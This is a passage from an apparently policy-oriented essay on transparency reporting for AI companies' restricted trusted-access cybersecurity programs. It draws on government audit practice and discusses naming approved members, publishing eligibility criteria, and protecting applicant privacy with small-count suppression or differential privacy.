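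The other audit, on staff accounts, is closer to a test of revocation. ExecutiveGov's *TSA Tightens IT Access Controls After DHS OIG Audit* (2026) reports that auditors sampled 362 of the 6,179 employees who left TSA in fiscal 2024 and found that TSA did not consistently disable their accounts within three days. For people fired for cause, TSA on average exceeded the limit of 30 minutes after notification. The auditors traced the delays to personnel policies that allowed staff extra time before alerting the IT office. TSA expects to finish updating its notification policies by 31 December. *TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds* (Wilkinson, 2026) adds that TSA has started reviewing access controls monthly.

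A trusted-access report could follow this pattern and give the sample, the limit, the result, the cause and a date for the fix. It should also state the number of late cases, since "not consistently" could mean five or 300. A finding in this form about OpenAI's August fault in Daybreak Blue would have given the cause, the number of accounts affected and the number of removed members who later qualified again.

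Each finding should stay on a public list until the auditor confirms the fix. This makes it harder to declare a problem solved too early. The DHS inspector general's office, for example, lists all three recommendations from a 2024 audit of TSA as still open. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, told lawmakers under oath that her department had implemented every recommendation from a classified audit of airport checkpoints. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that a memo from the inspector general undercut her testimony. Lawmakers with a dated list of open recommendations could have checked her answer immediately.

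The report should also include the company's reply. An inspector general's audit in October found that some airport workers had received security badges before completing their background checks. In its published reply, TSA confirmed a change in how it searches criminal records, a change that GAO had been unable to establish earlier in the year, according to Biometric Update's *TSA moves toward FBI national security checks as audit exposes identity failures*.

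This model's weakness is that it is slow. Inspector General Cuffari (2025) announced the audit of face and ID checks in January 2025, including its questions about passenger privacy. Announcing the scope early was good practice, because readers can notice if a promised question is dropped. But the results took almost 20 months, long enough for about five major AI model launches at the recent pace. AI companies should publish serious findings as soon as disclosure is safe and leave the rest for the half-yearly report.

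### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish now

| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eligibility rules | In outline | In detail for attack testing |
| Size of the program | "Thousands" of professionals in Daybreak | About 200 organisations in Glasswing by June |
| Names | 17 companies and four grant recipients in April | Some launch partners; no list of the June additions |
| Decision times | Apparently none | Expected times, but apparently no actual ones |
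| Refusals and appeals | Apparently none | Bans and appeals across the whole company |
| False approvals | The August fault, without a number | Apparently none |

Anthropic has the better starting point because it already publishes enforcement figures twice a year. Anthropic's current *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous half-year. The totals alone cannot show whether abuse increased, detection improved or Anthropic counted differently. They are also no use for judging vetting, because ten revocations in the Cyber Verification Program would make up less than one in a million of those bans.

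Anthropic can also report in a format that someone else has designed, as it did in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which fills in official templates with numbers and written explanations. A shared template for trusted access would let readers compare the two companies and make it harder for either to drop an item that becomes embarrassing. The companies could agree on one at the meetings planned under the White House accord.

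The report needs a separate section on government decisions. De Mooy asks officials to publish yearly figures on the models they review, how long the reviews take and how they end. She argues that secrecy should protect technical findings but not the "existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself". For access decisions, a company could similarly publish how many applicants officials approved, rejected or left waiting, even if the officials' criteria stayed secret.

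### Naming approved organisations

The main reason to name members is that access is valuable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of competitive advantage in security. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company grants access fairly unless they know who has it.

Even the short lists that the companies have published are informative. Of the 17 names on OpenAI's list, eight are financial firms, including Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and BlackRock, and nine are technology or security companies. None is a hospital or a power company. Cisco, Nvidia, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were also early partners in Anthropic's Glasswing, so a smaller security firm could have to compete against rivals with early access to both companies' models. The list covers only OpenAI's first supporters and does not give their tiers,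 so it cannot prove favouritism, but it helps identify questions to ask.

Publishing names also lets the public see conflicts of interest. Amazon, a Glasswing launch partner, is a major investor in Anthropic. OpenAI announced that Trail of Bits was among the first recipients of a $10 million API credit program. Two months later, Persona published a summary of Trail of Bits' favourable code review. The credits may have had no effect on the review, but anyone relying on it would want to know about them.

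IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ* reports that Anthropic would not disclose "the specific organizations or the list of countries publicly" for the group that joined Glasswing in June. Anthropic estimates that an attack on any one partner could affect more than 100 million people, which is a serious argument for caution.

If Samsung is named as a member, attackers learn that some of its engineers can use a restricted model, and that stealing an engineer's access might be easier than applying. They learn nothing new about how attractive Samsung is as a target. They might also guess that the company has a list of unfixed flaws, which is a reasonable guess about many members. Glasswing partners and Anthropic's own scans found more than 134,000 vulnerabilities, but Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports just over 9,300 patches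 released so far. One patch can fix several flaws, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but many flaws are probably still open.

In practice, secrecy has been patchy. IDM reported that the Financial Times had named 14 countries with new members, and the data company Rubrik confirmed that it had joined. RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* (2026) listed Okta, Samsung and NATO, among others. ArmorCode, a security company, promoted its approval for the Cyber Verification Program in comments published by SecurityBrief US. The public learns little about members unless they benefit from publicity and announce themselves.

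A workable rule would be to name every organisation in the upper tiers six months after approval, with its tier and any investment or large contract linking it to the AI company. The delay would give members time to secure their accounts and fix the worst flaws, though it would be too short for some. An organisation could ask to stay unnamed if it showed that naming it would create a specific danger. The auditor would check the reasons, and the report would state how many exceptions were made. The company should never name individual members, the employees who hold access or the systems they are testing.

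### Which rules to publish

Published criteria, like explanations of refusals, help attackers prepare better applications, but they also help honest applicants, who are usually far more numerous. Suppose 9,900 genuine applicants and 100 impostors apply. If publishing the list of accepted evidence lets another 4% of the genuine applicants and another 2% of the impostors succeed, the company correctly approves 396 more people and wrongly approves two more. If it publishes the device settings that trigger a fraud warning, it might help ten more impostors and hardly anyone else.

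These percentages are invented, and the balance is less favourable in the attack-testing tiers, where each false approval can do more harm. But they show why a company can publish its eligibility rules, which honest applicants can act on, and still keep secret its detection signals, which those applicants have little use for.

A company could test the claim with the covert applications described earlier. It would give half of the testers only a general description of the program and the other half the full criteria, and both groups would have the same time and money. If the second group got in much more often, the company would have evidence for keeping the criteria secret. The test would need to be large, because a difference between six approvals out of 30 and three out of 30 could easily be due to chance. Anthropic published its detailed evidence requirements only in October 2026, so it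 is too early to know what effect they have had.

The distinction between rules and signals also means a company could hide an eligibility rule by calling it a fraud signal, for example if its software rejects almost everyone who applies from a particular country. The auditor should therefore read the secret signals and state publicly whether any of them automatically excludes people because of their nationality, employer or type of work.

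### A country with four applicants

If the report shows that the company refused all four applicants from Iceland, anyone who knows that a particular researcher there applied will also know that the company refused her. In a small profession, her colleagues may well know that she applied.

The simplest protection is to suppress small counts, for example by replacing any count below ten with "fewer than 10". This can fail if readers can work out a hidden count from the rest of the table. If a report hides only Iceland's count but gives a total of 412 applicants, with 400 from Germany and eight from Malta, a reader can subtract to find that four came from Iceland. With a threshold of ten, the company would hide the counts for both Malta and Iceland, and a reader would learn only that the two countries had 12 applicants between them.

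Figures for a group above the threshold can still reveal individual results. If 12 people applied from one country and the company refused all 12, publishing those figures reveals every applicant's result. The company should merge such a country with others or wait until it has a full year of figures.

The alternative is differential privacy, which adds random noise to each count. The noise is set so that including or leaving out any one person changes the probability of any possible set of published results by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

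For a simple count, the company can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. If the distribution's scale is 1/ε, the noise will be within about 3/ε of zero 95% of the time. The table shows the resulting range for the published figure and how far the figure could raise the confidence of someone who initially thinks it 50% likely that the researcher applied.

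| ε | Highest confidence that she applied | True count of 4 | True count of 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1 to 7 | 397 to 403 |
| 0.5 | 62% | −2 to 10 | 394 to 406 |
| 0.1 | 52% | −26 to 34 | 370 to 430 |

At an ε of 1, noise that changes the count of 400 by less than 1% can change the count of four by 75%, which makes the smaller count little more than a guess. If the noise makes a count negative, the company can publish it as zero without weakening the privacy protection.

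Privacy losses add up across the report. An applicant who is refused and then appeals is included in the counts of applications, refusals and appeals. If each count has an ε of 1, the total is 3, and an observer's confidence could rise from 50% to 95%. To keep the total at 1, the company would have to use an ε of one third for each count, which would widen the range to about nine on either side. Later reports that include the same person add to the loss.

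For programs with a few thousand members, merging countries and suppressing small cells is probably the better choice. It is easier to explain, and the larger totals stay exact and still add up. Unlike differential privacy, which adds noise to the counts, it relies on the company to foresee what readers already know. Noise would make more sense if companies wanted to publish many detailed breakdowns or let researchers run their own queries.

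Noise is particularly unsuitable for the count of false approvals. If the company had admitted two impostors to its attack-testing tier, noise with an ε of 1 could turn the figure into zero or five. The company should publish the exact count for the whole tier, without breaking it down by country. Wherever the company uses noise, the auditor should draw the random numbers once and publish ε, because the company could otherwise redraw them until it got a flattering result.
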